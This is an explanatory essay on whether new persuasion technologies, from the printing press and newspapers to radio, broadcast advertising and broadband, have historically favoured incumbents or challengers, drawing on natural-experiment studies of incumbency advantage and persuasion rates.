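# Do new persuasion technologies favour incumbents or challengers? The historical record and what it suggests for frontier AI

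## What would it mean for a technology to favour incumbents or challengers?

A persuasion technology is a way of sending people messages meant to change what they believe or do. In politics, these technologies have included the printing press, newspapers, radio, television, direct mail, the web and now conversational AI, which can argue with voters one at a time. People have long disagreed about whom such tools serve. The economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) recall in *Persuasion*, their survey of the evidence, that Walter Lippmann in 1922 saw citizens as largely at the mercy of powerful persuaders, while Edward Bernays argued in 1928 that even distorted messages often inform people.

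An incumbent is whoever holds power now, which can mean a person, a party or a whole system of rule. A challenger is a candidate, party or movement trying to replace the incumbent. A new technology may affect the three kinds of incumbent differently.

### Three kinds of incumbent

An office-holder is an individual, such as a member of Congress seeking re-election. A governing party is the organisation that controls a government, and it can survive the defeat of many of its members. A regime is the ruling group and the arrangements that keep it in power, as in a one-party state. A governing party can lose an election without a change of regime.

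Even without any new technology, holding a seat can help a candidate while belonging to the governing party hurts. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* (2024) uses elections from 1954 to 2020 to estimate the chance that a sitting member of the US House of Representatives loses. In midterm elections, the average risk was 20.7% for members of the president's party and 2.3% for members of the other party.

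Broadband shows how a technology could hurt sitting legislators while helping the governing party. Trussler (2020), in *Get Information or Get in Formation*, followed its gradual spread across US congressional districts over four election cycles. As access grew, people voted more by party, so they split their tickets less often and the advantage of sitting legislators shrank. A legislator whose personal reputation has kept her in office might represent a district that leans towards the other party, which also governs nationally. If broadband turned voters' attention to the national party label, she would lose and the governing party would gain a seat. Her defeat would count as a win for challengers in a tally of office-holders, even though it strengthened the party already in power.

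A new technology can unseat individual office-holders and still strengthen the regime they serve. Suppose citizens of a one-party state use a new medium to expose a corrupt mayor, and the central government removes him. The regime may then be more secure than before. So findings about legislators, which are the most precise available, do not carry over to regimes, where the worries about lasting control are gravest.

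### Measuring the incumbency advantage

The rate at which incumbents win is a poor measure of how much holding office helps them. In 2024, 372 of the 383 House incumbents who ran again kept their seats, or 97%, according to IVN's *We Already Know Who Will Win 81% of US House Races*. Yet FairVote, which campaigns for electoral reform, estimates in *U.S. House results can be predicted with 98% accuracy* that the boost from incumbency that year was only 1.1 percentage points, a record low, down from about six in the 2000s. Most members won because their districts favoured their party.

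The incumbency advantage is the extra vote share, or extra chance of winning, that comes from holding the office, apart from the candidate's quality and party. Erikson and Titiunik (2015), in *Using Regression Discontinuity to Uncover the Personal Incumbency Advantage*, divide the personal incumbency advantage into direct benefits, such as name recognition and services to constituents, and the indirect benefit of strong opponents deciding not to run against an incumbent. Both are hard to isolate because good candidates tend to win and keep winning, so a simple comparison of incumbents with newcomers would mix the effect of talent with the effect of office.

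Lee (2008), in *Randomized experiments from non-random selection in U.S. House elections*, got round this by comparing districts that Democrats barely won with districts they barely lost. Districts where the Democrat got 50.1% of the vote should, on average, be similar in partisanship and candidate quality to those where the Democrat got 49.9%, so which candidate took office was close to random. Any gap in the Democratic vote between these districts at the next election should therefore be the effect of having won. *Distributional Discontinuity Design* (2026), which re-analyses the data, reports that Lee found a gap of 7 to 8 points. Statisticians call the method a regression discontinuity design, after the jump in results at the 50% line.

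Lee's figure measures the advantage to a party of having won the seat, whoever runs next time. Erikson and Titiunik wanted to measure the advantage to the person, and they noticed that Lee's method counts it twice. Suppose incumbency is worth 7.56 points in an evenly divided district. If the Democrat barely won, she runs again as the incumbent and gets 57.56%. If she barely lost, the Republican has the incumbency advantage and the Democrat gets 42.44%. The gap is 15.12 points, twice the value of incumbency. The 7.56 and 15.12 are Erikson and Titiunik's estimates from 399 House races outside the southern and border states between 1968 and 2008, with a 95% interval for the personal advantage of 4.9 to 11.1 points. Halving the gap works only for races that began with no incumbent, since an incumbent who barely survives is probably a weaker candidate than average.

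Caughey and Sekhon questioned the coin-flip assumption in 2011, warning that the design may not be valid for postwar House elections. *Much Ado About Nothing* defends the design against their criticism. The incumbency advantage also varies. For British parliamentary elections, *Regression Discontinuity Designs for Functional Data and Random Objects in Geodesic Spaces* (2025) finds an advantage of about 1.1 points for the Conservatives and essentially none for Labour.

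Media can change the size of the incumbency advantage. *Press Coverage and Accountability in State Legislatures* (Myers 2025) finds an average advantage of 4 points for US state legislators' parties, and about 1 point more where conditions for local newspaper coverage are one standard deviation better. Local papers therefore raised the advantage while broadband lowered it, though both brought voters more information. The most likely explanation is that the information was about different things. Local papers cover the legislator, whereas Trussler's results suggest that internet access led voters to put national considerations ahead of local ones.

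Researchers of online campaigning have mostly compared strong and weak political actors. The equalization hypothesis is that a new medium narrows the gap between the two. The normalization hypothesis, which *Functional, Relational, and Discursive Normalization* attributes to David Resnick in 1998, is that existing inequalities reappear in the new medium. Neither is quite a claim about incumbents, because normalization would favour a rich challenger over a poorly funded office-holder.

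### Four links between a tool and a victory

A technology changes who holds power only if four steps occur, and a study can measure an effect at any of them. First, somebody must adopt the technology. Second, the message must have reach, meaning that some share of the relevant public receives it and pays attention. Third, it must have a persuasive effect, meaning an average change in attitude or vote among those who received it compared with those who did not. Fourth, that change must alter who wins.

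Most studies measure only one or two of these, which does not establish the others. Adoption is the easiest to observe. Druckman, Kifer and Parkin (2013), in *U.S. Congressional Campaign Communications in an Internet Age*, found that candidates in 2008 made little use of new web tools, and that their use depended partly on their status in the race and on how far a tool limited their control of the message. This is useful evidence about who takes risks with a new medium, but not about whether anybody was reading. If challengers adopt a tool first, they may do so because they have less to lose.

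Reach does not guarantee persuasion either. In two studies, published in 1944 and 1954, Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and their co-authors followed survey respondents through US presidential campaigns. After months of intensive political messages, most of them were more convinced of the views they started with, and very few had changed party.

The step from gaining votes to winning office is most often skipped. If both sides use an equally persuasive tool on equal numbers of people, their gains may cancel out. If the gains fall in safe seats, they don't change who wins. Even a large and lasting advantage in votes may not reduce an incumbent's risk of defeat. *How American Politics Ensures Electoral Accountability in Congress* shows this for the House, where the incumbency advantage has ranged between 2 and 10 points since the 1950s while the average chance of an incumbent's defeat has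 stayed near 11%.

An incumbent's risk of losing depends on both her expected vote and how widely results vary around it. Suppose she expects 52% of the vote, and results are normally distributed around that figure with a standard deviation of 1.6 points. Her chance of falling below 50% is about 11%. If she expects 60% but the standard deviation is 8 points, the chance is still about 11%. A technology that added eight points to the average incumbent's vote could therefore leave incumbents no safer if it also made results less predictable.

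### The persuasion rate

To compare messages that reached different numbers of people, economists use the persuasion rate: roughly, the percentage of those who received a message, and were not already going to do what it asked, who then did it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the formula as

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

Here T is the treatment group, such as towns where a new television channel is available, and C is the comparison group, such as towns where it is not. yT and yC are the shares of each group that take the action being studied, such as voting for the party the channel supports. eT and eC are the shares that actually receive the message. y0 is the share that would take the action with no message. Researchers often cannot observe y0, so they use yC instead.

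Suppose exposure to the channel is 40 points higher in the first group of towns, the party's vote there is 2 points higher, and half the public would have voted for the party anyway. Dividing 0.02 by 0.40 gives 0.05, a persuasive effect of 5 points among the additional viewers. Dividing that by 0.5, the share still open to persuasion, gives f = 10%. In a group of 1,000 voters, this means 400 more watch the channel. Of those, 200 already support the party, and 20 of the other 200 are persuaded to vote for it, which raises its vote by 2 points.

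Channels with the same persuasion rate can have very different effects on a vote. If exposure had differed by 4 points instead of 40, an equally persuasive channel would have moved the vote by only 0.2 points. A small effect can also accompany a high persuasion rate. DellaVigna and Gentzkow imagine a mailing that raises turnout by one point. If only 10% of the target group received it and 80% were going to vote regardless, the persuasion rate is 50%. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (2024) points out that a small average effect may mean that the message was weak or that few people were left to persuade.

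In a 1998 field experiment in New Haven, Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned messages urging people to vote among 29,380 voters. Door-to-door canvassing raised turnout from 44.8% to 47.2%, although canvassers spoke to only 27% of the households they were meant to visit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 15.6% for canvassing and 1.0% for mailers with the same content, so the channel mattered a great deal. But the experiment measured turnout in a congressional election, and getting a sympathetic person to the polls is a different task from changing their mind about a candidate.

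A persuasion rate is only as accurate as the estimate of reach behind it. *Blameocracy* (2025), a study of political blame on Twitter that uses donations as its outcome, estimates a rate of 0.94% if every user in the average county could have seen the rhetoric. Changing only that assumption, so that a tenth of users could have seen it, raises the rate to about 9.45%.

A deeper objection is that when people differ in how they respond, f does not in general equal the true persuasion rate of any population, as Jun and Lee (2018) show in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*. They also show that the usual approximation can exceed 100%, and the journal version adds that the measure often overstates the true rate. Their analysis assumes that a message pushes nobody away from the view it promotes, which is a generous assumption for partisan messages. Persuasion rates are best read as a rough common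 scale, good for telling 1% from 15% but not for ranking 8% against 10%.

### Why users and non-users are a bad comparison

Comparing a partisan channel's viewers with everyone else cannot by itself show the channel's effect, because people choose what to watch. If 70% of viewers vote Republican and 45% of non-viewers do, the 25-point gap may exist only because Republicans are more likely to tune in. Comparing candidates who use a new tool with those who do not has the same problem. The users may be better funded, more desperate or better at campaigning, and any of these could affect the result.

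An experiment solves the problem by assigning the message at random, but nobody can randomly assign radio or the internet to half a country. The best alternative is a natural experiment, which uses an accident of geography, timing or law to compare otherwise similar people with and without a technology. DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan did this for Fox News, the conservative US cable channel. After allowing for certain local characteristics, whether a town's cable system had added the channel by 2000 was largely a matter of chance. They could therefore compare everyone in towns that had the channel, viewers or not, with everyone in towns that didn't, and use the difference in viewing to estimate the effect on those who watched.

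Myers relies on the accidental overlap between newspaper markets and legislative districts. The leading newspapers in Milwaukee and Madison, Wisconsin, each have 81% of their city's market, but the Milwaukee paper sells across the state and has only 6% of its readers in its home city, compared with 24% for the Madison paper. A paper with more of its readers in a legislator's district has more reason to write about that legislator, whatever the legislator does. Myers confirmed that such papers do cover the legislator more, using nearly a million articles from 272 newspapers, before using the pattern to study votes.

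Natural experiments like these may not measure the effect a researcher set out to study. Erikson and Titiunik note that their own method estimates the value of holding office in close races and may reveal little about safe seats. Comparing towns that have a new channel with towns that lack it also misses whatever the channel changes in every town at once, such as which candidates a national party chooses or how its opponents respond. A natural experiment can therefore give a sound estimate of how much a medium influenced its audience and still miss much of the medium's effect on who governs.

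## How could cheaper persuasion change the balance between unequal sides?

When a new technology cuts the cost of reaching a voter, both sides of a contest can usually afford more contacts. Whether the richer or the poorer side gains more depends on how contacts turn into influence. Two simple models, with invented budgets and prices, illustrate this by producing different results. In both, side A has $10 million, side B has $1 million, and the sides are otherwise identical. Side A might be a sitting legislator, a governing party or a wealthy challenger.

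### A contest for shares

In the first model, the sides compete for shares of a fixed amount of influence. Side A's share is

A^g / (A^g + B^g)

where A and B are the budgets and g sets how strongly influence responds to money. If g = 1, influence is proportional to spending, so a side that spends ten times as much as its opponent has 10/11 of the influence, or 91%. If g = 0.5, money has diminishing returns and A's share is 76%.

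An equal price cut for both sides doesn't change the balance here. If a contact costs a tenth of what it did, each side makes ten times as many, and the ratio between them is still ten to one. But with g = 1, a tenfold cut for B alone would make the contest even, and one for A alone would raise A's share from 91% to 99%.

### A limited number of voters

The contest model ignores the fact that a campaign can run out of new people to reach. The second model, a saturating one, includes that limit:

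reach = 1 − exp(−contacts/voters)

The formula describes contacts that land on voters at random. With a million voters and a million contacts, some people hear from the campaign several times and about 37% never hear from it, so reach is 63%. A second million contacts would raise reach to 86%, and a third to 95%. For an electorate of one million, the two budgets give these results:

| Price per contact | Reach of A ($10 million) | Reach of B ($1 million) | Gap in points |
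|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 9.5% | 1.0% | 8.5 |
| $10 | 63.2% | 9.5% | 53.7 |
| $3.90 | 92.3% | 22.6% | 69.7 |
| $1 | 100.0% | 63.2% | 36.8 |
| $0.10 | 100.0% | 100.0% | under 0.1 |

When contacts are expensive, few voters hear from either side, so almost every new contact reaches someone new. Cutting the price from $100 to $10 buys A another 900,000 contacts and B only 90,000, so the gap in reach grows from about 9 percentage points to 54. The gap peaks at about 70 points when a contact costs roughly $3.90. By then, most of A's additional contacts go to people who have already heard from it, while most of B's still reach someone new. Further price cuts therefore help B more, and the gap shrinks to 37 points at $1 and almost nothing at $0.10.

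The turning point depends on the size of the electorate as well as the budgets. With the same money and ten million voters, the gap would peak at 39 cents instead of $3.90. If each side's message adds 2 points to its support among the people who receive it, even the peak gap of 70 points gives A just 1.4 points of the vote, enough to decide only a close race.

The two models disagree most when contact is almost free. In the contest model with g = 1, A still has 91% of the influence, while in the saturating model it has no advantage in reach. Which model is more accurate depends on what happens when voters hear from both sides. A keeps much of its advantage if repetition persuades them or if messages compete for the same few minutes of their attention, but its extra messages are wasted if hearing each case once is enough.

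Cheap contact also frees money for other uses. At $0.10 each, 4.6 million contacts would let either side reach 99% of a million voters for $460,000. That would leave A about $9.5 million and B $540,000 for organisers, research and everything else a campaign buys. A could then outspend B in those areas by nearly 18 to 1.

### Entry, recognition, risk and access

In both models, the sides differ only in their budgets, and a technology changes only the price of a contact. Four mechanisms outside the models could matter as much.

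One is the fixed cost of entry, which is what a campaign must pay before it can reach any voters, such as the cost of a studio or a team of consultants. If this were $900,000, B would have $100,000 left for contacts and, at $10 each, would reach 1% of the million voters. Removing the fixed cost would raise B's reach to 9.5%, but A's only from 60% to 63%. Cheaper entry therefore favours poorer campaigns, and it may bring in candidates who would otherwise have stayed out. More candidates can also help an incumbent, though, by splitting the opposition vote. Under first-past-the-post, a governing party with 40% support loses to a single opponent with 60% but beats two opponents who split that 60% evenly.

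Challengers also tend to gain more from becoming known. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Larreguy, Marshall and Snyder (2016) model a voter who knows what a dominant party would do in office but is unsure about its rival. The voter dislikes risk, so she values the rival at what she expects from it minus half the variance of her beliefs. If the variance is 1, her uncertainty lowers her valuation of the rival by 0.5. Advertising that reduces the variance to 0.75 shrinks that penalty to 0.375, even if her expectations stay the same. The dominant party gains nothing from this, because she already knows what to expect from it. But she also has a bias towards the dominant party, perhaps out of loyalty or because it hands out benefits locally, and if that bias is very strong, no amount of advertising will win her over.

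A third difference is willingness to take risks. Consider a challenger who expects 46% of the vote, with a normally distributed result and a standard deviation of 2 points. Her chance of passing 50% is about 2%. A new campaign tool that doubled the standard deviation would raise that chance to 16%, even if it won her no votes on average. If the tool also lowered her expected vote by a point, her chance would still be 11%, so it would be worth using. Her opponent has the opposite incentive, to avoid tools that make the result less predictable.

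Congressional campaigns fit this pattern. In 2009 Druckman, Kifer and Parkin reported, from candidates' websites over three election cycles, that incumbents and challengers campaign differently in ways that reflect different attitudes to risk. In *Campaign Rhetoric and the Incumbency Advantage* (2020), they add that incumbents campaign on their familiarity and their work for the district, and that voters then rely on these when they choose. In a summary for the LSE, they write that challengers are more negative and more likely to discuss issues, and that incumbents seeking re-election do better by campaigning very little. A technology that draws voters into arguments about policy might therefore suit challengers. But the incentive to gamble comes from being behind, so an incumbent who expects to lose has it too.

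The last mechanism favours incumbents, because holding office can bring privileged access to data or channels. In *Controlling the Airwaves*, Boas and Hidalgo (2011) studied Brazil's community radio stations, which have a range of only one kilometre and are formally run by local civic groups. The law requires the stations to avoid political campaigning and to present several viewpoints. A ministry with wide discretion grants the licences, and members of the national Congress can press it to approve an application. Boas and Hidalgo compared city council candidates who barely won in 2000 or 2004 with those who barely lost. Winning raised the approval rate for later applications by 14 to 27 percentage points, more than doubling it in three of their four estimates.

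They then matched candidates who had a station before the next campaign with similar candidates who did not. A station raised a candidate's vote share by 17% and the chance of winning by 28%. This second comparison is weaker than the first, because well-connected politicians may be better at winning both licences and votes. A small station was also unusually valuable in this setting, since half of the winning council candidates received 290 votes or fewer. Still, the study shows how a cheap medium intended for community groups can become a benefit of holding office.

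### Does a challenger's money go further?

Jacobson (1978), in *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections*, analysed US House and Senate races from 1972 and 1974 and found that challengers' spending affected the result much more than incumbents' spending. He proposed that spending made challengers familiar to voters, as incumbents already were before the campaign began, and found evidence for this in surveys from the same two elections.

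Saturation could produce the same result even if incumbents and challengers differed only in how much they spend. At $10 a contact in the model above, another $1 million would add 8.6 points to B's reach but 3.5 to A's, because A has already spent more. If incumbents usually outspend their opponents, their last dollar will buy less than a challenger's even if voters know both candidates equally well.

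A more damaging possibility is that spending responds to how close candidates expect the race to be. LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending* reports that both sides spend more as the margin narrows, and that incumbents in competitive races raise more to defend themselves. Suppose every $250,000 buys an incumbent one point of the vote. A safe incumbent who would have got 64% spends $250,000 and gets 65%. A threatened one who would have got 48% spends $1 million and gets 52%. A comparison of the two would show the bigger spender doing 13 points worse, even though her money saved her seat. Comparing challengers in this way overstates the effect of their money, because donors give to challengers who look likely to do well.

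Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno argued that this problem, along with differences in the quality of challengers, had led Jacobson to underestimate the effect of incumbents' money. Using House races from 1978, they predicted each incumbent's spending from their spending in the previous election, to remove the part that responded to the current threat. They found that incumbents' spending had a substantial effect. Jacobson replied in 1990 with criticisms of their model and new evidence for his original conclusion. Green and Krasno's method works only if past spending has no other connection with the current vote, which is doubtful because an incumbent in a marginal seat may have faced serious threats, and spent heavily, in both years.

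In 1994, Steven Levitt compared House races between the same two candidates to see whether changes in their spending went with changes in their votes. This removes any lasting difference in the quality of the candidates or the partisanship of the district. He found that spending had very little effect on results. Bernardo da Silveira's 2007 thesis chapter, *Propaganda eleitoral e desempenho dos candidatos*, points out that a candidate's reputation can change a lot in the two years or more between such contests. Levitt allowed for scandals, but his measure recorded only seven of them in 633 elections. The chapter also argues, drawing on the economist Andrea Prat, that candidates may win donations by adopting policies that voters dislike. The measured effect of spending would then combine the votes gained through advertising with the votes lost because of those policies.

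None of these studies settles whether challengers' money works better than incumbents', because the candidates and their donors chose how much to spend. A cleaner test needs an outside rule that sets how much exposure each side gets.

### Evidence from allotted airtime

Brazil has such a rule. Candidates cannot buy television advertising, and broadcasters must give them free airtime. In the first round of an election for governor, under the rules from 1998, the law divides a third of this time equally and the rest according to how many seats each candidate's coalition holds in the lower house of Congress. If nobody wins a majority, the top two candidates meet in a runoff a few weeks later, with equal time. A candidate's share of airtime therefore changes sharply between rounds for reasons unrelated to her recent popularity or fundraising, while her record and her state stay the same.

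Da Silveira and De Mello (2011), in *Campaign Advertising and Election Outcomes*, used the change in airtime between rounds and found that television advertising had a large effect on elections for governor. The earlier thesis chapter, which covers 35 runoffs for governor and 105 for mayor, finds that extra airtime raised a candidate's chance of election. The evidence is clearer for the mayoral races, but that may be because there were so few races for governor.

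The averages for governors fit that conclusion. First-round leaders had 30% of the airtime, compared with 24% for the runners-up, and led them by 7 percentage points. With equal time in the runoff, the lead fell to 4 points. These averages alone prove little, because supporters of the eliminated candidates also had to choose between the finalists. The eliminated candidates may have endorsed a finalist, and the runoff campaign may have differed in other ways. The Brazilian work is good evidence that exposure can win votes, but weaker evidence on whether a challenger gains more than an incumbent from the same exposure. Borba and Cervi examined 1,281 Brazilian candidates between 2002 and 2014 and found that the relative importance of airtime, spending and the government's popularity depended on the type of candidate.

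Mexico provides a more direct comparison between parties. The Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) held the presidency from 1929 to 2000 and stayed strong in many poorer and rural areas afterwards. Its main rivals were the conservative National Action Party (PAN) and the left-wing Party of the Democratic Revolution (PRD). A 2007 reform banned paid political advertising on radio and television. Instead, every station had to carry 41 minutes of party advertisements a day. The electoral authority divided 30% of this time equally among the parties and 70% according to their votes at the previous national legislative election. In states holding their own elections at the same time, it used state results to divide 15 of the 41 minutes.

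A station followed the formula for the state where its transmitter stood, even if its signal crossed into another state. Neighbouring communities could therefore hear different mixes of party advertisements, depending on which AM signals reached them. Larreguy and colleagues compared such neighbours within a kilometre of the edge of a station's coverage in the 2009 and 2012 legislative elections. Their sample included 16,239 electoral precincts, mostly rural.

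Giving the PAN one more percentage point of the available advertising, at other parties' expense, raised its vote share by 1.2 points. The same increase raised the PRD's vote share by 0.7 points, though that estimate is less precise. Extra advertising for the PRI had no detectable effect. To check that they were not picking up differences in the stations' news coverage, Larreguy and colleagues applied the post-reform formula for allocating advertising to the 2006 election, which took place before the reform. The advertising shares that parties would have received did not systematically predict their votes.

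Voters' familiarity with the PRI is a better explanation for this pattern than saturation. After seven decades of PRI rule, most voters had firm opinions about the party. The two parties were broadcasting similar amounts, with the PAN's share of advertising ranging from 21% to 35% across the sample and the PRI's from 19% to 35%, but only the PAN gained. The effects were also larger in less developed precincts, where surveys showed that voters knew less about politics. They were strongest where another party was locally dominant with around half the vote, and weaker where the local contest was already close or the dominant party was overwhelming. Larreguy and colleagues cite a similar finding from Chile's 1988 plebiscite on Augusto Pinochet's rule, in which opposition advertising worked and advertising for the regime did not.

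The size of the Mexican effects is less certain than their direction. When Larreguy and colleagues extended their estimates to the whole country, the PAN's gain per point of advertising fell from 0.96 points in 2009 to 0.34 in 2012, and the PRD's fell from 0.86 to 0.10. They suggest that advertising had less effect in 2012 because the presidential race was hard-fought.

The party that benefited most, the PAN, held the presidency during both elections. Its advertising worked better where another party was locally dominant, which suggests that the effect depends on how well local voters already know a party, not on whether it governs. A new technology could therefore help a little-known office-holder as well as a little-known challenger. Consistent with this, Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw report that television advertisements in the United States between 2000 and 2018 had much larger effects in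 races below the presidential level, where voters usually know less about the candidates.

The Brazilian and Mexican rules also removed the spending advantage that both models depend on, because no party could use a larger budget to buy more airtime. These countries tested the effect of dividing a fixed supply of advertising more equally. Cheaper advertising on an open market would help little-known candidates in the same way, but it would also let the richer side buy more.

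## What did the printing press, newspapers and early radio do to those in power?

Researchers have used natural experiments to study early printing and American radio because no rule divided access to either among rival sides, the way Mexico's rules later divided airtime. These experiments rely on a town's distance from the first press, the year a printer died or a hill that weakened a radio signal. The incumbents studied range from the Catholic Church to a single US president.

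### Presses and the Reformation

In 1517 the Catholic Church had a near-monopoly on religion in western Europe. That October Martin Luther, a theologian at Wittenberg in Saxony, circulated 95 theses against abuses in the Church. Printers in Leipzig, Nuremberg and other cities soon published them, and by 1520 his writings had sold over 300,000 copies. Some historians conclude that without printing there would have been no Reformation, the movement that split the Protestant churches from Rome. Others doubt it, because only about 30% of townspeople could read. But people read the reformers' pamphlets aloud in public, and the pamphlets were short, cheap and easy to hide.

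Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, found that cities with at least one press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600 than those without one.

In a 2012 version of the paper, however, Rubin makes a simple comparison and reports that European cities with presses were, if anything, less likely than others to turn Protestant. Printers went where they had customers, and the Church was one of the biggest, ordering indulgences, papal decrees, prayer books and propaganda for a crusade against the Turks. Cities with bishops therefore tended to attract presses, and they were also slower to leave the Church.

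To get round this, Rubin used each city's distance from Mainz, where Johannes Gutenberg invented the movable-type press around 1450. The early printers were Gutenberg's apprentices and partners, who kept the method of casting metal type secret, so printing spread outwards from Mainz. Rubin used distance and other characteristics to predict whether a city would have a press, then tested whether cities with a higher predicted chance were more often Protestant. This instrumental-variable method works only if distance from Mainz affected a city's religion solely through printing. Rubin also allowed for each city's distance from Wittenberg and from Zürich, the base of another leading reformer, Huldrych Zwingli.

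The 2012 version gives these estimates of how much a press raised a city's chance of being Protestant, in percentage points:

| Year | Adjusting for city characteristics only | Using distance from Mainz |
|---|---|---|
| 1530 | no clear effect | 52.1 |
| 1560 | 9.4 | 43.6 |
| 1600 | 11.0 | 28.7 |

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Rubin argues that the figures in the last column are much larger because the Church's early demand for print had hidden the effect in the simpler analysis. But distance from Mainz probably mattered most for small towns, since a large city would have attracted a printer anyway. The larger figures may therefore describe small towns near Mainz better than Cologne or Nuremberg. Rubin also tried a different statistical model, which gave weaker results. Its estimate for 1600 was negative, though too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

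The effect also faded over the century. Rubin suggests that politics came to matter more, that other cities acquired presses, and that the Catholic Church began to fight back.

### Competition among printers

A press helped the reformers less if its owner depended on the authorities. Dittmar and Seabold (2015), in *Media, Markets and Institutional Change*, studied over 108,000 books and pamphlets from German-speaking Europe and used the language of the religious works to measure how Protestant or Catholic they were. They then compared cities by the number of printing firms each had just before the Reformation. One additional firm was associated with about 20% more Protestant content. The biggest difference was between cities with two or three firms and those with one or none.

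City councils, which mostly opposed the reformers at first, gave official work to a favoured printer. These official printers were not early supporters of the Reformation, probably because they feared losing the council's orders. A city's other printers had less to lose, and religious controversy helped them stand out from their competitors, so more competition meant more printers willing to offend the council. In a later summary for the LSE, Dittmar and Seabold add that book prices in a city fell by 25% when another firm entered the market.

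In *New media and competition*, Dittmar and Seabold (2019) confirm the link between competition and content using the deaths of master printers shortly before 1517. A death often broke up agreements between firms and let new firms in, and its timing had nothing to do with the city's religious mood. This helps rule out the possibility that open-minded cities simply attracted both printers and reformers.

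They also studied the laws that reformers passed from the 1520s, after winning power in a city, to reorganise its churches, welfare and schools. The number of printers before the Reformation strongly predicted whether a city under a feudal lord would pass such a law, but the relationship was fairly weak in the self-governing "free cities". Print seems to have mattered most where challengers had few other ways to organise.

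### Who gained, and how rulers responded

The Church clearly lost out in the Reformation, but this was only partly a victory for challengers, because many of the winners already held power. The popular movements drew on lesser merchants and guild members whom the city elites had shut out of government, and they often began without any prince's support. Elsewhere, princes and city leaders welcomed the reformers as allies against the Church. Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman (2018), in *Religious Competition and Reallocation*, found that secular authorities acquired enormous wealth from the monasteries that closed during the Reformation.

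Rulers also learned to control printing. In the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union of German and neighbouring territories, ordinances in 1530, 1548 and 1577 restricted what people could print and sell. Katholische Akademie in Bayern's *Banned books and censorship* describes the book commissions in Frankfurt and Leipzig as a response to the mass of reformist writing. The Catholic Church published an Index of Forbidden Books, which Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert's *Freedom of the Press* uses to study censorship.

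Authorities were sometimes slow to censor printed books. Venice was a major centre of printing, yet Comino, Galasso and Graziano report in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* that its printers faced very little censorship until 1547, thirty years after Luther's theses. A shift in the European balance of power then brought the republic closer to the papacy, and the Inquisition began to police its books.

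Licensing gave printers a reason to cooperate. The Antwerp printer Christophe Plantin published more than forty editions of an officially approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*. Forbidden books circulated secretly or came from presses outside the censors' territory. The CAGE Research Centre (2022) adds that censorship encouraged creative people to move to places that resisted it. No single ruler controlled all of Europe, so a ban in one territory could push printing into another.

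### American newspapers

Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson (2011) provide a broader test for newspapers that does not depend on a single upheaval. In *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics*, they used the openings and closings of US daily papers from 1869 to 2004, concentrating on the years up to 1928. They looked for changes in voting that coincided with an opening or closing, and allowed for trends that might already have been under way. For example, a growing town might gain both a newspaper and more active voters, but its growth would usually be gradual, while a newspaper opens on a particular date.

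One more newspaper raised turnout in presidential and congressional elections by about 0.3 percentage points. The first paper in a market had a much larger effect than the second or third. During the Reformation, by contrast, the move from one printer to several mattered most. The findings may differ because the two studies measure different things. A single newspaper can tell people that an election is coming and who is standing, but a dissident movement needs a printer who is willing to publish it.

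Partisan papers had no detectable effect on the parties' vote shares, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. A likely reason is that Republicans bought Republican papers and Democrats bought Democratic ones, so most readers already agreed with what they read.

Gentzkow and his co-authors also found no clear evidence that newspapers systematically helped or hurt incumbents. This finding is weaker than the one about parties because it does not exclude a modest effect, so it may be compatible with Myers's estimate that better conditions for local coverage add about a point to the advantage of state legislators' parties. An average near zero could also result from opposite effects, if newspapers helped competent office-holders and exposed bad ones.

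Italian evidence gives some support to that idea. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) examines newspapers that entered or left medium and large cities between 1993 and 2010. A new newspaper raised turnout, the mayor's chance of re-election and the efficiency of the city government, but did not affect the kind of people who became politicians. Mayors may have kept their jobs partly because scrutiny made them govern better. If so, a medium can help incumbents without weakening voters' control over them.

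Newspapers could also have helped governing parties in a less healthy way, if those parties had used their power to shape the press. In *Do Newspapers Serve the State*, Gentzkow, Petek and colleagues tested whether a party that controlled a state's government between 1869 and 1928 changed the number, circulation, prices or content of the state's Republican and Democratic dailies. One test followed states as control passed between the parties. Another compared narrow wins of a governorship or legislative majority with narrow losses.

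Neither test showed that the party in power changed the partisan balance of the press, and the results rule out even modest effects. There was little sign of influence even where the political stakes were high or newspapers had little commercial revenue to lose.

The one exception was the South during Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War. Republicans governed southern states with the support of newly enfranchised Black voters and federal troops, while most white residents were Democrats. Many Republican papers had few paying readers and survived on official printing contracts, which they lost when the Democrats regained control. This dependence probably isn't the whole explanation, since commercially weak papers elsewhere did not follow the same pattern. Reconstruction was also a violent struggle over who could vote and hold office, which gave the governing party far more reason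 to build up a friendly press.

### Radio for and against Roosevelt

Radio spread through American homes in the 1920s and 1930s. President Franklin Roosevelt, who took office in 1933, used it to explain his policies directly to the public in broadcasts called Fireside Chats. Pedemonte (2020), in *Fireside Chats*, compared cities with different exposure to a 1935 broadcast about new social programmes, and found that spending on durable goods rose in the more exposed cities. Listeners acted on what they heard, but higher spending is only indirect evidence that the broadcast helped Roosevelt politically.

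Radio also changed what politicians did for voters. In a 1999 draft, Strömberg argued that people who follow the mass media are more likely to respond to campaign promises and to punish politicians for cuts that hurt them, so a politician who wants votes should direct benefits towards them. He tested the idea in *Radio's Impact on Public Spending* (2004), using a major relief programme within the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression. The programme began while radio was still spreading, so some counties had many more listeners than others.

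Counties with many listeners received more relief money. Poor counties with high unemployment also received more, but the effect of radio remained large after Strömberg allowed for these and other differences. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause and effect than one based on the death of a printer, because households that could afford a radio differed from their neighbours in many ways.

This result could be good or bad for incumbents. Radio made some voters harder to ignore, which constrained politicians. But only those in office had relief money to distribute, and better-informed voters were more likely to notice who had sent it. Strömberg measured spending, not votes, so we cannot tell from the study which effect mattered more at the next election.

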